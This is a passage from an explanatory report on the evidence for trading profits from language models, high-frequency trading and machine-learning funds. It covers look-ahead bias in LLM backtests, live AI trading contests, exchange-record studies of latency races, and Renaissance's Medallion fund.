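About 82% of the headlines appeared outside trading hours. For these, the simulated strategy bought shares with good news at the next opening, shorted those with bad news, and closed every position at the end of the day. The scores matched the direction of the price jump from the previous close to the opening on 93% of days. The market was closed when these headlines appeared, so a trader who read them could not have earned that jump, only the drift after the opening. That drift averaged 34 basis points a day before costs, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97.

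Bad news accounted for 26 of the 34 basis points, so most of the profit required short selling. The drift was also much larger for small companies, where a change from a bad score to a good one raised the day's return by about one percentage point, compared with 0.17 points for the others. Prices adjusted immediately to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but drifted after news of insiders' share dealings.

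The strategy had a turnover of about 190% a day, so a round-trip cost of 10 basis points reduced its return by about 19 basis points a day. Over the whole period, the cumulative return was about 700% without costs, more than 300% at 5 basis points per round trip and more than 100% at 10. At 20, the strategy lost money because costs of about 38 basis points a day exceeded what it earned. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit it.

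The profit also shrank over time. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the t-statistic.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 3.3 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 2.3 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 0.8 |

If the strategy was as volatile in 2024 as over the whole period, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 implies a return of about 14 basis points a day, too little to cover a 10-basis-point round-trip cost. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the decline suggests that investors had started using the same tools, though they accept market conditions may have contributed. Five months is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. Lopez-Lira told i3-invest in *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

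The study has unusually good evidence that the model caused the profit, because it applied the same trading rule to other models' scores. Trading on GPT-3.5's scores produced a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while using scores from older and smaller models such as GPT-2 produced negative ratios.

### Models that have already read the outcome

Backtests of language models can suffer from look-ahead bias, which separating training from test data in the usual way does not prevent. Suppose a researcher asks a current model to score the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". The model's training data may include reports that the earnings were poor, so it may score the headline as bad news. The backtest would then show a profit that nobody could have earned in 2019.

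Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested how much GPT-4o had memorised. The model could give the exact level of the S&P 500 on some past dates. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were fewer than ten of them.

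They also argue that accuracy on dates before the cutoff is no evidence of skill. A correct answer could come from good analysis or from memory, and a wrong one could come from a model that has memorized the outcome but answers as if it had not. Tasks whose answer does not depend on later events, such as finding a company's name in a document, are mostly safe. But training on accounts of the 2008 crisis may change how a model judges whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic, so that task is not safe.

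#### Hiding the company's name

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 score both versions. If the profits came from the model's memory of later returns, hiding the names should have reduced the profits. The table shows average returns in basis points a day, before costs.

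| Headlines | Company named | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|
| From the web, 2015 to September 2021 (before the training cutoff) | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| From the web, October 2021 to December 2022 (after it) | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Before the cutoff, hiding company names raised returns, although the difference was clearly significant only for the Thomson Reuters headlines. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. When Pfizer announced that it would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name hidden, it called the news good, and Allergan's shares rose 6%. The deal collapsed six months later, which may have influenced the first answer.

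This suggests that look-ahead bias did not produce most of the profit from GPT-3.5's headline scores. But hiding names does not always stop a model from recognizing the company. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. For Apple, it also gave the correct quarter and year 93% of the time. A transcript contains far more clues than a headline, and GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-3.5.

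#### Using only earlier text

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text written before the test period. In 2023 Glasserman and Lin thought repeatedly retraining a language model would be infeasible for the foreseeable future, but several teams have since trained series of models with successive training cutoffs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes DatedGPT, one example of this approach. It also examines the limits of filtering out contaminated forecasts by testing whether particular texts were in the training data. Such filters can miss the problem Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe, because a model that never saw a given headline may still have learned the outcome from a later article. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that detects the bias but does not try to remove it.

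The simplest precaution is to test only on dates after the cutoff, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did. But newer models have later cutoffs, which leaves shorter periods for testing them.

### Agents in longer backtests

Early tests of trading agents were small. The original FinMem test covered five stocks over six months, and the original TradingAgents test covered three stocks over three months. Several popular test stocks, such as Tesla and Amazon, were already famous successes when researchers chose them.

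Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, using a system they call FINSABER. They charged a broker's standard commission of about half a cent a share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order. The table shows percentage returns from October 2022 to April 2023, with a simple average in the last column. FinAgent is another agent, and ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its past values.

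| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −20.5 | 43.1 | −13.3 | 21.2 | 7.6 |
| FinMem, as first reported | 61.8 | 36.4 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 31.6 |
| FinMem, repeated with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 32.5 | 2.8 | −7.1 | 12.0 |
| FinMem, repeated with GPT-4o | 5.3 | 16.2 | −20.1 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| FinAgent, repeated with GPT-4o | 27.4 | 25.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
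| ARIMA | 15.0 | 23.8 | −4.8 | 44.8 | 19.7 |

The repeated tests fell far short of FinMem's reported average return. Different language models and undisclosed settings in the original may explain part of the gap. ARIMA had a higher average return than any of the retested agents, but six months of data on four stocks is too little to show that it is better.

When Li and colleagues extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market, the agents' advantage largely disappeared. They were too cautious when the market rose, so they earned less than buying and holding, and they took heavy losses when it fell.

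FINSABER gave the agents only information from before each trade, but it could not remove what GPT-4o had learned in training. Most of the 20 years tested fell before the model's training cutoff, so look-ahead bias should, if anything, have helped the agents. That makes their poor results more convincing. But the agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and much newer models are now available.

*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test of more recent models by Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University. The models managed portfolios of Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with all identifying information removed. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the CSI 300 index, while a Kimi model lost 24.2%. If Qwen's return relative to the index had a volatility of 20% a year, its lead would have a t-statistic of a little over 1. Qwen was also the best of several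 models, so luck could plausibly explain its lead.

### Live contests

Live trading prevents look-ahead bias because the outcomes have not happened yet. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which the research company Nof1 gives each model real money and the same prompts, and the models pay real fees. Each model makes its trading decisions minutes or hours apart, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

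In the first season, from October 18 to early November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a cryptocurrency's price and never expire, with positions of up to 20 times the money in the account. They received market data but no news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Return over 17 days |
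|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

The average return was −28%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports somewhat different balances for the four losing models, with losses of 42% to 59%. Neither account compares the models' returns with the return from holding bitcoin.

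Some of the losses came from trading too often. Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made only 43. If each of Gemini's trades was twice the size of its account and cost 0.05% of the trade's value, Gemini would have lost about a fifth of its money to trading costs.

Season 1.5 began on November 20, 2025 and ended in early December. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest: a basic one, one with strict limits on losses, one in which models could see their rivals' rankings, and one that allowed maximum leverage. Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across the four versions and 34.6% in the one with visible rankings. Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418 trades in one version, while Grok made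 158 under the same prompt.

Nof1 also found that small changes in a prompt's wording greatly affected how often a model traded and how much it risked. *AlphaForgeBench* reports that a model can make drastically different trades each time it runs, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Running one account per model therefore shows little about the model itself.

Other contests have had mixed results. In a 2026 test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU), models traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index with the same data and leverage. HKU says each model started with $100,000. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that after six weeks Qwen had gained nearly 10%, while GPT and GLM had roughly broken even. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days and found that a model's rank as a chatbot did not predict its trading results. *When Agents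 Trade* (Qian, 2025) introduced a continuing contest across several markets that compares both models and the agents built around them.

The AI blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) is more favourable, and reports that an AI agent's real-time assessments predicted stock returns.

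### How little a few weeks can show

For a trader to reach a t-statistic of 2, the yearly Sharpe ratio has to be at least 2 / √years.

| Test | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| HKU's currency test | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days | 5.4 |
| Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline test | 2 years and 8 months | 1.2 |

After six weeks, a trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would be ahead about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill. Noise also weakens LiveTradeBench's finding about chatbot rankings, because over 50 days it could hide a real connection between rankings and trading results.

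Qwen's 22% gain in the first Alpha Arena is also weak evidence of skill. If daily cryptocurrency returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% and a trader's position averages three times the account's value, the account's return over 17 days has a standard deviation of 3 × 2.5% × √17 = 31%. A trader with no skill and no trading costs would then have about a 24% chance of gaining 22% or more. Among six such traders making unrelated bets, the chance that at least one would do so is about 80%.

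The losses are somewhat more informative, because frequent trading is costly whichever way prices move. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded from the two seasons that letting a language model manage money entirely on its own does not yet work. He thinks the models are good at gathering information but poor at deciding when and how much to trade. That was a fair summary of the 2025 models, but these contests cannot show whether the models of late 2026 have the same weaknesses.

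### What a convincing trial would need

A convincing trial would fix the model, prompt and trading rules in advance, use only dates after the training cutoff, run each model several times and publish every result after fees and price impact. It would be hard to run for long enough, because reliably detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 1 takes years, as calculated earlier, and AI companies replace their models within months. If the true ratio were 3, a trial of about ten and a half months would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Trading the shares of hundreds of companies could help an agent reach such a ratio, since they offer more independent bets than a few cryptocurrencies that tend to rise and fall together.

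The trial should also compare the agent with holding the market and with a simple program that trades the same assets under the same limits. A firm could randomly assign each day's trades in each share to the agent or the simple program, much as AHL assigned its orders.

Nof1 plans longer contests that include buy-and-hold and momentum strategies for comparison. Its second season, which will focus on its own models, had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina.

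## Exchange records of which fast traders profit

Financial regulators can obtain records that identify the firm behind each trade, so they can follow every trader in a market for years, whereas Alpha Arena followed a few accounts for a few weeks. Public order-book data leave out the firms' names. With the names, a researcher can add up what each firm earned from its actual trades, without having to guess whether an order would have filled, as in a backtest. The records also include firms that lost money or gave up.

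Few researchers get to use such records. In 2012 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) suspended its outside research programme after a complaint from the world's largest operator of derivatives exchanges, according to *HFT research re-release prompts questions*. The affected papers included a study of high-frequency trading profits, which the CFTC cleared for re-release in February 2014.

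### Sixteen fast firms in Swedish shares

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses reports to the Swedish financial regulator from January 2010 to December 2014. The reports cover trades in 25 large Swedish companies on every venue, including exchanges in London. The researchers identified 16 HFT firms from their websites and trade association membership. Selecting firms by how they traded gave almost the same list.

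A firm's daily revenue is the cash from its sales, minus the cost of its purchases, plus the value of any leftover shares at the closing price. Fees and the costs of staff and computers are not deducted. To measure reaction time, the researchers looked for cases where someone traded against a firm's waiting order and the firm sent a market order for the same share on the same exchange within the next second. They defined a firm's reaction time as the delay that only the fastest 0.1% of these reactions beat. For the fastest firm, this delay fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

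The table ranks the 16 firms separately on each measure. A dollar was worth about 7.8 kronor at the end of 2014.

| Average for a firm | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day, kronor | −7,572 | −487 | 6,990 | 31,968 | 61,354 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Trading per day, millions of kronor | 4 | 7 | 64 | 508 | 909 |
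| Reaction time | 42 µs | 209 µs | 23 ms | 48 ms | 509 ms |

High-frequency trading was not reliably profitable. At least four of the 16 firms lost money on average, even before costs, and the median firm earned only about $900 a day in these shares. But the records leave out futures and options, so a firm that lost money on shares may have made it back on a matching futures position.

### More trades rather than better ones

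Baron and colleagues then compared firms by their monthly speed rank, allowing for differences in inventory, holding period and use of market orders. The first two columns below show their estimates, and the last shows revenue divided by volume.

| Speed rank in the month | Revenue per day, kronor | Trading per day, millions of kronor | Revenue per million traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the five fastest | 10,894 | 198 | 55 |
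| Second to fifth | 26,345 | 399 | 66 |
| Fastest | 50,984 | 680 | 75 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five, mostly because it traded more than three times as much. Baron and colleagues found no stable connection between a firm's speed and its revenue per krona traded. Fast firms caught more of the profitable trades but were not clearly better at choosing them. One would expect this if many firms see the same opportunity and the first to arrive takes it.

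Rank also mattered more than absolute speed. Once the researchers accounted for whether a firm was among the fastest, its reaction time in microseconds did not clearly improve their estimate of its revenue. They got similar results by counting how often a firm was first in the queue when a new price level opened, instead of timing its reactions.

Speed helped both kinds of trading. In the ten seconds after a market order, the price moved about 16% further in favour of the five fastest firms than of slower firms. The five fastest also suffered less adverse selection, because their waiting orders were less likely to be filled just after index futures had moved against them.

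### Two upgrades to the exchange's connections

Fast firms might also have had better staff or models, which would make speed look more valuable than it is. Two upgrades at Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange allow a partial check. In March 2011 and September 2012, the exchange offered a faster connection to firms with servers in its data centre, and the speed ranking of firms changed.

| Daily average | Before | After |
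|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the three firms that moved up, kronor | 9,537 | 52,770 |
| Revenue of the four firms that moved down, kronor | 31,557 | 32,811 |
| Trading of the firms that moved up, millions of kronor | 416 | 537 |
| Trading of the firms that moved down, millions of kronor | 449 | 398 |

The two changes in revenue differ by about 42,000 kronor a day, a statistically significant gap despite the tiny sample. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because firms chose whether to buy the faster connection, and those that did may also have improved their software in the same months.

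The upgrades also fit poorly with the finding that speed brings more trades rather than more profitable ones. The firms that moved up traded only 29% more, yet their revenue rose more than fivefold, so most of the increase came from earning more on each krona traded. However, with only seven firms, the difference between the groups in revenue per krona traded was not significant. The upgrades are better evidence that speed itself causes some of the profit, but the ranking of all 16 firms over five years is a better guide to how it does so.

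### Revenue that lasted and newcomers that left

The same firms tended to stay ahead. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above the average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. The figure for the Sharpe ratio was 0.76. Luck alone would produce a figure near zero, which is roughly what researchers find for mutual funds.

The industry's total revenue did not shrink either. It averaged about 166,000 kronor a day in the first half of 2010 and 193,000 in the second half of 2014, with a peak of 349,000 in between. But revenue per million kronor traded fell from 100 to 44 while trading volume tripled. Competition therefore reduced the profit on a typical trade, and the firms maintained their total revenue by trading more, possibly because they were all competing for a fairly constant number of opportunities.

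That total went to a few firms. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, was between 0.28 and 0.35 for revenue. Three equal firms would give 0.33. Daily luck inflates the revenue index, since the researchers calculated it for each day and left out firms that lost money. For trading volume, which is less erratic, the index was between 0.19 and 0.30, equivalent to three to five equal firms.

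In its first month of trading a share, a firm earned about 1,900 kronor a day less from that share than established firms did. The average firm earned only about 800 kronor a day per share, so these newcomers probably lost money. They were also tens of milliseconds slower, and on any given day they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to stop trading the share for good. Some were experienced firms adding another share, so the results may understate how hard it is to start a new firm.

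### US index futures

*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), the study that the CFTC held back, covers E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index from August 2010 to August 2012. It identifies 85 accounts that traded at least 5,000 contracts on a typical day while holding small positions. The median account had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 4.3. At that level, the study's 17 months of data are more than enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the returns.

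The ratio is much higher than the Swedish median of 1.6. Part of the difference may come from the selection rule, which includes only accounts with high volume and small positions and so leaves out struggling or riskier firms. The futures study also reports revenue before subtracting the cost of staff, computers and data.

The median account's alpha was 22% a year, calculated as if traders put up the full value of every contract. They had to deposit only about a tenth of that value, so the return on the money they tied up was probably several times higher. A high percentage return on a small deposit can still be a modest sum. An earlier draft, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), put the combined HFT profit in this market at just over $23 million for August 2010, or about $1 million per trading day.

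Accounts that mostly traded against other people's waiting orders did best, with an average alpha of 91%, compared with 23% for those that mostly posted orders and waited. The first group made about 45% of its revenue from other high-frequency traders, so fast trading partly moved money from one high-frequency firm to another.

### Counting races in London

Neither study could measure how much of the revenue came from latency arbitrage. Suppose US share futures jump in Chicago, leaving a share in London too cheap. Several firms send orders to buy it at the old price while the seller tries to cancel. Ordinary order-book records contain only the winner's message, because a failed order never changes the book.

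Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, had the missing messages. Using its legal powers, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares in the FTSE 350 index, for 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

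1. At least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
2. At least one tried to trade at that price, while the others tried to trade or to cancel.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The second trader acted too soon to be responding to the first.

The last condition was that messages arrive within a set time window. They calculated it by adding 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they had seen, to the time the exchange took to answer the first message. The window was usually about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500. If messages had arrived at random, a share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, would have had fewer than four sets of messages this close together a day. The actual average was 537 races a day, or about one a minute.

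The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first but was delayed inside the exchange's computers. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for an average FTSE 100 share, yet they accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

Six firms won 82% of the races and were the first to fail in 87%. The most successful firm won about 21% of FTSE 100 races and was the first to fail in another 18%. Four of the six mostly tried to trade against other traders' quotes. These four did 57% of the buying and selling against waiting orders in races but had posted only 11% of those orders, while firms outside the top six had posted 58%. Speed gave market makers little protection. When another trader hit their quotes in a race, the top six firms lost 1.7 basis points on average,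 compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

Winners earned on average about half a tick per share, or just under £2 per race, measured against the mid-price ten seconds later. In 29% of races the winner had lost money by then, so this was not riskless arbitrage.

### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

About 71,000 races a day at £1.85 each come to some £132,000. Dividing by the value of all trading in these shares, roughly £3.2 billion a day, gives 0.42 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues multiplied this rate by the value of share trading on the world's exchanges, which their figures imply was about $114 trillion in 2018:

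$114 trillion × 0.42 / 10,000 ≈ $4.8 billion

The result depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest time allowed for a race | Share of trading volume | Prize in basis points | Worldwide total for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds | 21% | 0.42 | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | $8.4 billion |

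For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the same rates give a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion.

These ranges cover only the uncertainty about what counts as a race. In London, daily race profits closely followed trading volume, which supports multiplying by volume for other days on the same exchange but gives weaker support for applying the rate to other countries. US exchanges supply more than half of the worldwide total, and the same share trades on many of them at once, more than in London, which could create more races. The calculation leaves out private trading venues, futures and currencies, while some exchanges' volumes include opening and closing auctions, which the researchers would have preferred to exclude. The $5 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of profits before firms pay for the technology to compete for them.

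### Why competition does not remove the prize

In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that this prize comes from the rules of the exchange. An exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if ten firms see the same news at the same instant, one firm's message must come first. If every firm halves its reaction time, one still wins and the prize stays the same size. They estimated that one such type of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

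Market makers recover the losses through the spread. In a simple version of the model, as Aquilina and colleagues set it out, the spread settles where

rate of investor trades × h = (rate of public jumps + rate of private jumps) × L

Here h is half the spread, and L is what the market maker loses when the share's value jumps and somebody trades at the old price. A public jump comes from news that all fast firms see at once, and a private jump comes from news that only one trader knows. Suppose an hour has 20 investor trades, one public jump and four private jumps. Each trade is for one share, and each jump is 5 cents. L is then 5 − h, and the equation, which has no term for speed, gives h = 1 cent. The market maker earns 20 cents from investors and loses the same amount on the jumps, 4 cents on each of the five.

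Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Arriving ten microseconds early would rarely matter, and firms that wanted the same outdated quote would have to outbid one another, so the seller would get close to the new value. The equation then no longer includes the public jump, and h falls by 17% to 0.83 cents.

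The rates in this example are invented, but Aquilina and colleagues' estimate for London is also 17%. They divided race profits by the spread that traders paid outside races, which in the example is 4 cents divided by 24 cents. With the other definitions of a race, the saving ranges from 7% to 42%.

The theory predicts a lasting prize, but if every firm could buy the same speed, spending on speed would use up the prize and leave no lasting profit, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The Swedish evidence suggests that not every firm can buy the same speed. Baron and colleagues think secrecy and restrictive employment contracts may stop know-how from spreading to new firms. They also examined the published accounts of five trading firms for 2009 to 2015 and found that 27% to 65% of trading revenue remained after the trading and technology costs they listed. Those costs do not appear to include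 most staff pay.

### Whether fast traders lower costs for others

High-frequency traders also narrow spreads by competing as market makers. The futures study summarises earlier research that used exchange upgrades and fee changes as natural experiments and generally found that HFT improved liquidity and lowered costs for institutions and individuals. Fast firms' revenue per trade is also small. In Sweden it was 0.1 to 0.4 basis points of other traders' volume, depending on the month, while half the spread cost 2 to 6 basis points.

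This is compatible with the London results. The 17% saving is the difference in cost between today's market and one with the same fast market makers but no races, so it does not imply that trading was cheaper before it was computerized. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading reduced costs overall, though they note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds. Batch auctions are meant to keep these lower costs while removing the races.

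### The models behind the orders

These records identify the firm behind an order but not the program that decided to send it. Winning a race may require no forecast beyond a rule that one price should follow another. In 2015, the winning firm was usually 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, which might have been enough time to run a small neural network on today's chips. On Eurex in 2025, the fastest firms were only nanoseconds apart, which left no time for one. Firms can start an order before deciding whether to send it, which Celent compares to keeping a hand on the buzzer in a game show. Eurex limits how often a firm can do this to 30,000 data frames a second. These newer figures show that the race has continued, but they do not include each firm's profit.

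Nearly four-fifths of London's trading took place outside races, where forecasting models have more scope. Only about half of the Swedish HFT firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and Baron and colleagues suggest the others may have used their computers to extract more information from news and orders. Firms outside the five fastest still earned about 11,000 kronor a day on average. Some of that may have come from machine learning, but exchange records can't show how much, because a regression, a neural network and a trader's handwritten rule can all produce the same order.

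The Swedish records end in 2014 and the futures records in 2012, when deep learning was only beginning to attract wide interest. Leading HFT firms were already earning persistent revenue by then, with Sharpe ratios that few other investors approach. Speed explains a well-documented part of that revenue, and statistical models simpler than deep learning may explain some of the rest. A trading firm that has thousands of GPUs and earns high revenue today may therefore owe much of that revenue to advantages that firms like it had before they bought GPUs.

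## Returns of funds that use machine learning

Hedge funds report returns as a percentage of their capital, after trading costs, so these returns are easier to judge than an HFT firm's daily revenue. But most hedge funds choose whether to disclose their returns, and few explain how they earned them. The most remarkable record belongs to Medallion, which Renaissance Technologies started in 1988.

### Medallion and its siblings

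From 1988 to 2021, Medallion returned 66% a year before fees and 39% after them, according to Institutional Investor. The gap is wide because Renaissance charges 4% of the fund's assets a year and takes 36% to 44% of the profits. A 66% return falls to 62% after the 4% charge and to about 40% after a 36% profit share.

The yearly figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book on Renaissance, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed them in a short paper, which Whyte (2020) describes in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. Medallion had no losing year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Cornell calculated that $100 invested in the fund would have grown to nearly $399 million, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. An investor who knew in advance each month whether shares or Treasury bills would do better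 would have ended with $331,288.

The calculation that $100 in Medallion grew to $399 million leaves out fees and assumes that investors could leave their profits in the fund, so no investor actually got that return. A steady 39% a year after fees would have turned $100 into about $2.7 million. Medallion earned more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018 but stayed at about $10 billion, so it must have paid out most of what it made. Whyte says the fund closed to outside money in 1993, while Institutional Investor says 2005. It probably stopped taking new investors in 1993, and the last outsiders probably left in 2005.

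Luck is an implausible explanation, because a fund with an even chance of making money each year would do so 31 years in a row about once in two billion attempts. The reliability of the figures is a bigger concern, since Renaissance does not publish Medallion's accounts. A US Senate investigation into the firm's taxes partly supports them. According to *How Banksters And Hedge Funds Scam The Tax Code With “Fictional Derivatives”*, on the blog David Stockman's Contra Corner, one type of contract with two banks brought Renaissance about $34 billion in trading profits.

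Medallion holds thousands of positions at once, some bought and some sold short, for up to one or two weeks. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If the typical price move is 2%, that success rate earns about 3 basis points per trade, less than the one-cent spread on a $20 share (5 basis points). Campbell Harvey of Duke University therefore suspects that Medallion is exceptionally good at keeping its trading costs low.

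According to the blog's account of the Senate report, Renaissance made 26 to 39 million trades a year. If every trade were an independent bet, the Sharpe ratio would be between 75 and 95. That is implausibly high, so many of the trades must have been parts of larger positions or bets on the same thing.

Mercer and his co-chief executive, Peter Brown, had worked on speech recognition at IBM, where programs learned language patterns from data, so statistical learning was part of Renaissance's approach long before the deep-learning boom. But Harvey also attributes the fund's returns to low staff turnover, which keeps the firm's methods secret, and to the firm's refusal to let the fund grow. Zuckerman cites better data and cheap borrowing as well. Outsiders cannot measure how much each factor contributed.

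Renaissance's two main funds for outside investors provide a rough comparison. The table uses figures from Whyte for 2018, investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020) for March 2020, Hedgeweek for 2024, Institutional Investor for October 2025, and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* for 2026.

| Period | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Institutional Diversified Alpha |
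|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76% before fees | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| March 2020 | – | −17% | −13% |
| 2024 | 30% | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| October 2025 | – | −14.4% | −15.6% |
| January to October 2026 | – | 12.3% | 22.4% |

After fees, Medallion's 2018 return would have been about 40%, still far ahead of the other two. All three funds come from the same firm, so its expertise in machine learning cannot explain the difference. The outside funds follow different strategies from Medallion's, and the Institutional Equities fund alone held almost $36 billion at the start of 2020. Short-lived signals that support a $10 billion fund might not have supported one that large.

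Medallion is strong evidence that a trader can make large profits after trading costs for decades. But people study it because it has the best record among thousands of funds, so it is poor evidence of what machine learning would add to an ordinary fund.

### Finding the funds that use AI

Studies of many funds can estimate a more typical gain, but researchers first have to identify which funds use machine learning. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2025) infers this from the shares that US mutual funds hold. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) relies on hedge funds' descriptions of their strategies. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (ESMA, 2025) searches the documents that funds give investors. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues,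 2025) compares funds' trades with ChatGPT's output. *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance* looks for AI specialists among funds' employees.

| Study | Funds | Sign of AI use | Difference in returns | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 5,024 US share funds, 2002–2022 | Holdings match a neural network's forecasts | 2.4–3.0% a year between the top and bottom tenths, before fees | Up to two years for a given fund, and stronger after 2010 |
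| Chen and colleagues | 7,896 US hedge funds, 2005–2024 | Strategy description names AI techniques | About 0.5% a month before 2017 | None measurable afterwards |
| ESMA | 44,000 EU funds, of which 145 use AI | Investor documents mention AI | Not significant | – |
| Sheng and colleagues | Hedge funds and other investment companies | Trades match ChatGPT's output | 2–4% a year for hedge funds, none for others | Too recent to judge |
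| *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance* | Hedge funds | Employees' online profiles | 2.64% a year | – |

### Holdings that match a neural network's forecasts

Hu and colleagues trained a network like the one Gu, Kelly and Xiu used for ranking stocks, and added information from company filings, earnings calls and 697 million news articles. Each quarter they gave every stock a score from −5, for the tenth with the lowest predicted returns, to +5 for the highest tenth. A fund's own score is the sum, over all stocks, of

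(weight in the fund − weight in its benchmark index) × the stock's score

Each fund's benchmark is whichever of 21 common indices it resembles most. If a fund moves 10% of its money from the index's lowest-scoring stocks (−5) to its highest-scoring ones (5), the fund's score is (−0.1 × −5) + (0.1 × 5) = 1. The top tenth of funds averaged 0.87 and the bottom tenth −1.35.

Before fees, the top tenth had an alpha of 1.1% to 1.4% a year. More than half of the gap between top and bottom therefore came from the bottom funds doing badly. Fees averaged about 1% a year across all the funds, so investors in the top tenth kept an alpha of perhaps 0.1% to 0.4%, or slightly more because these funds charged less than average.

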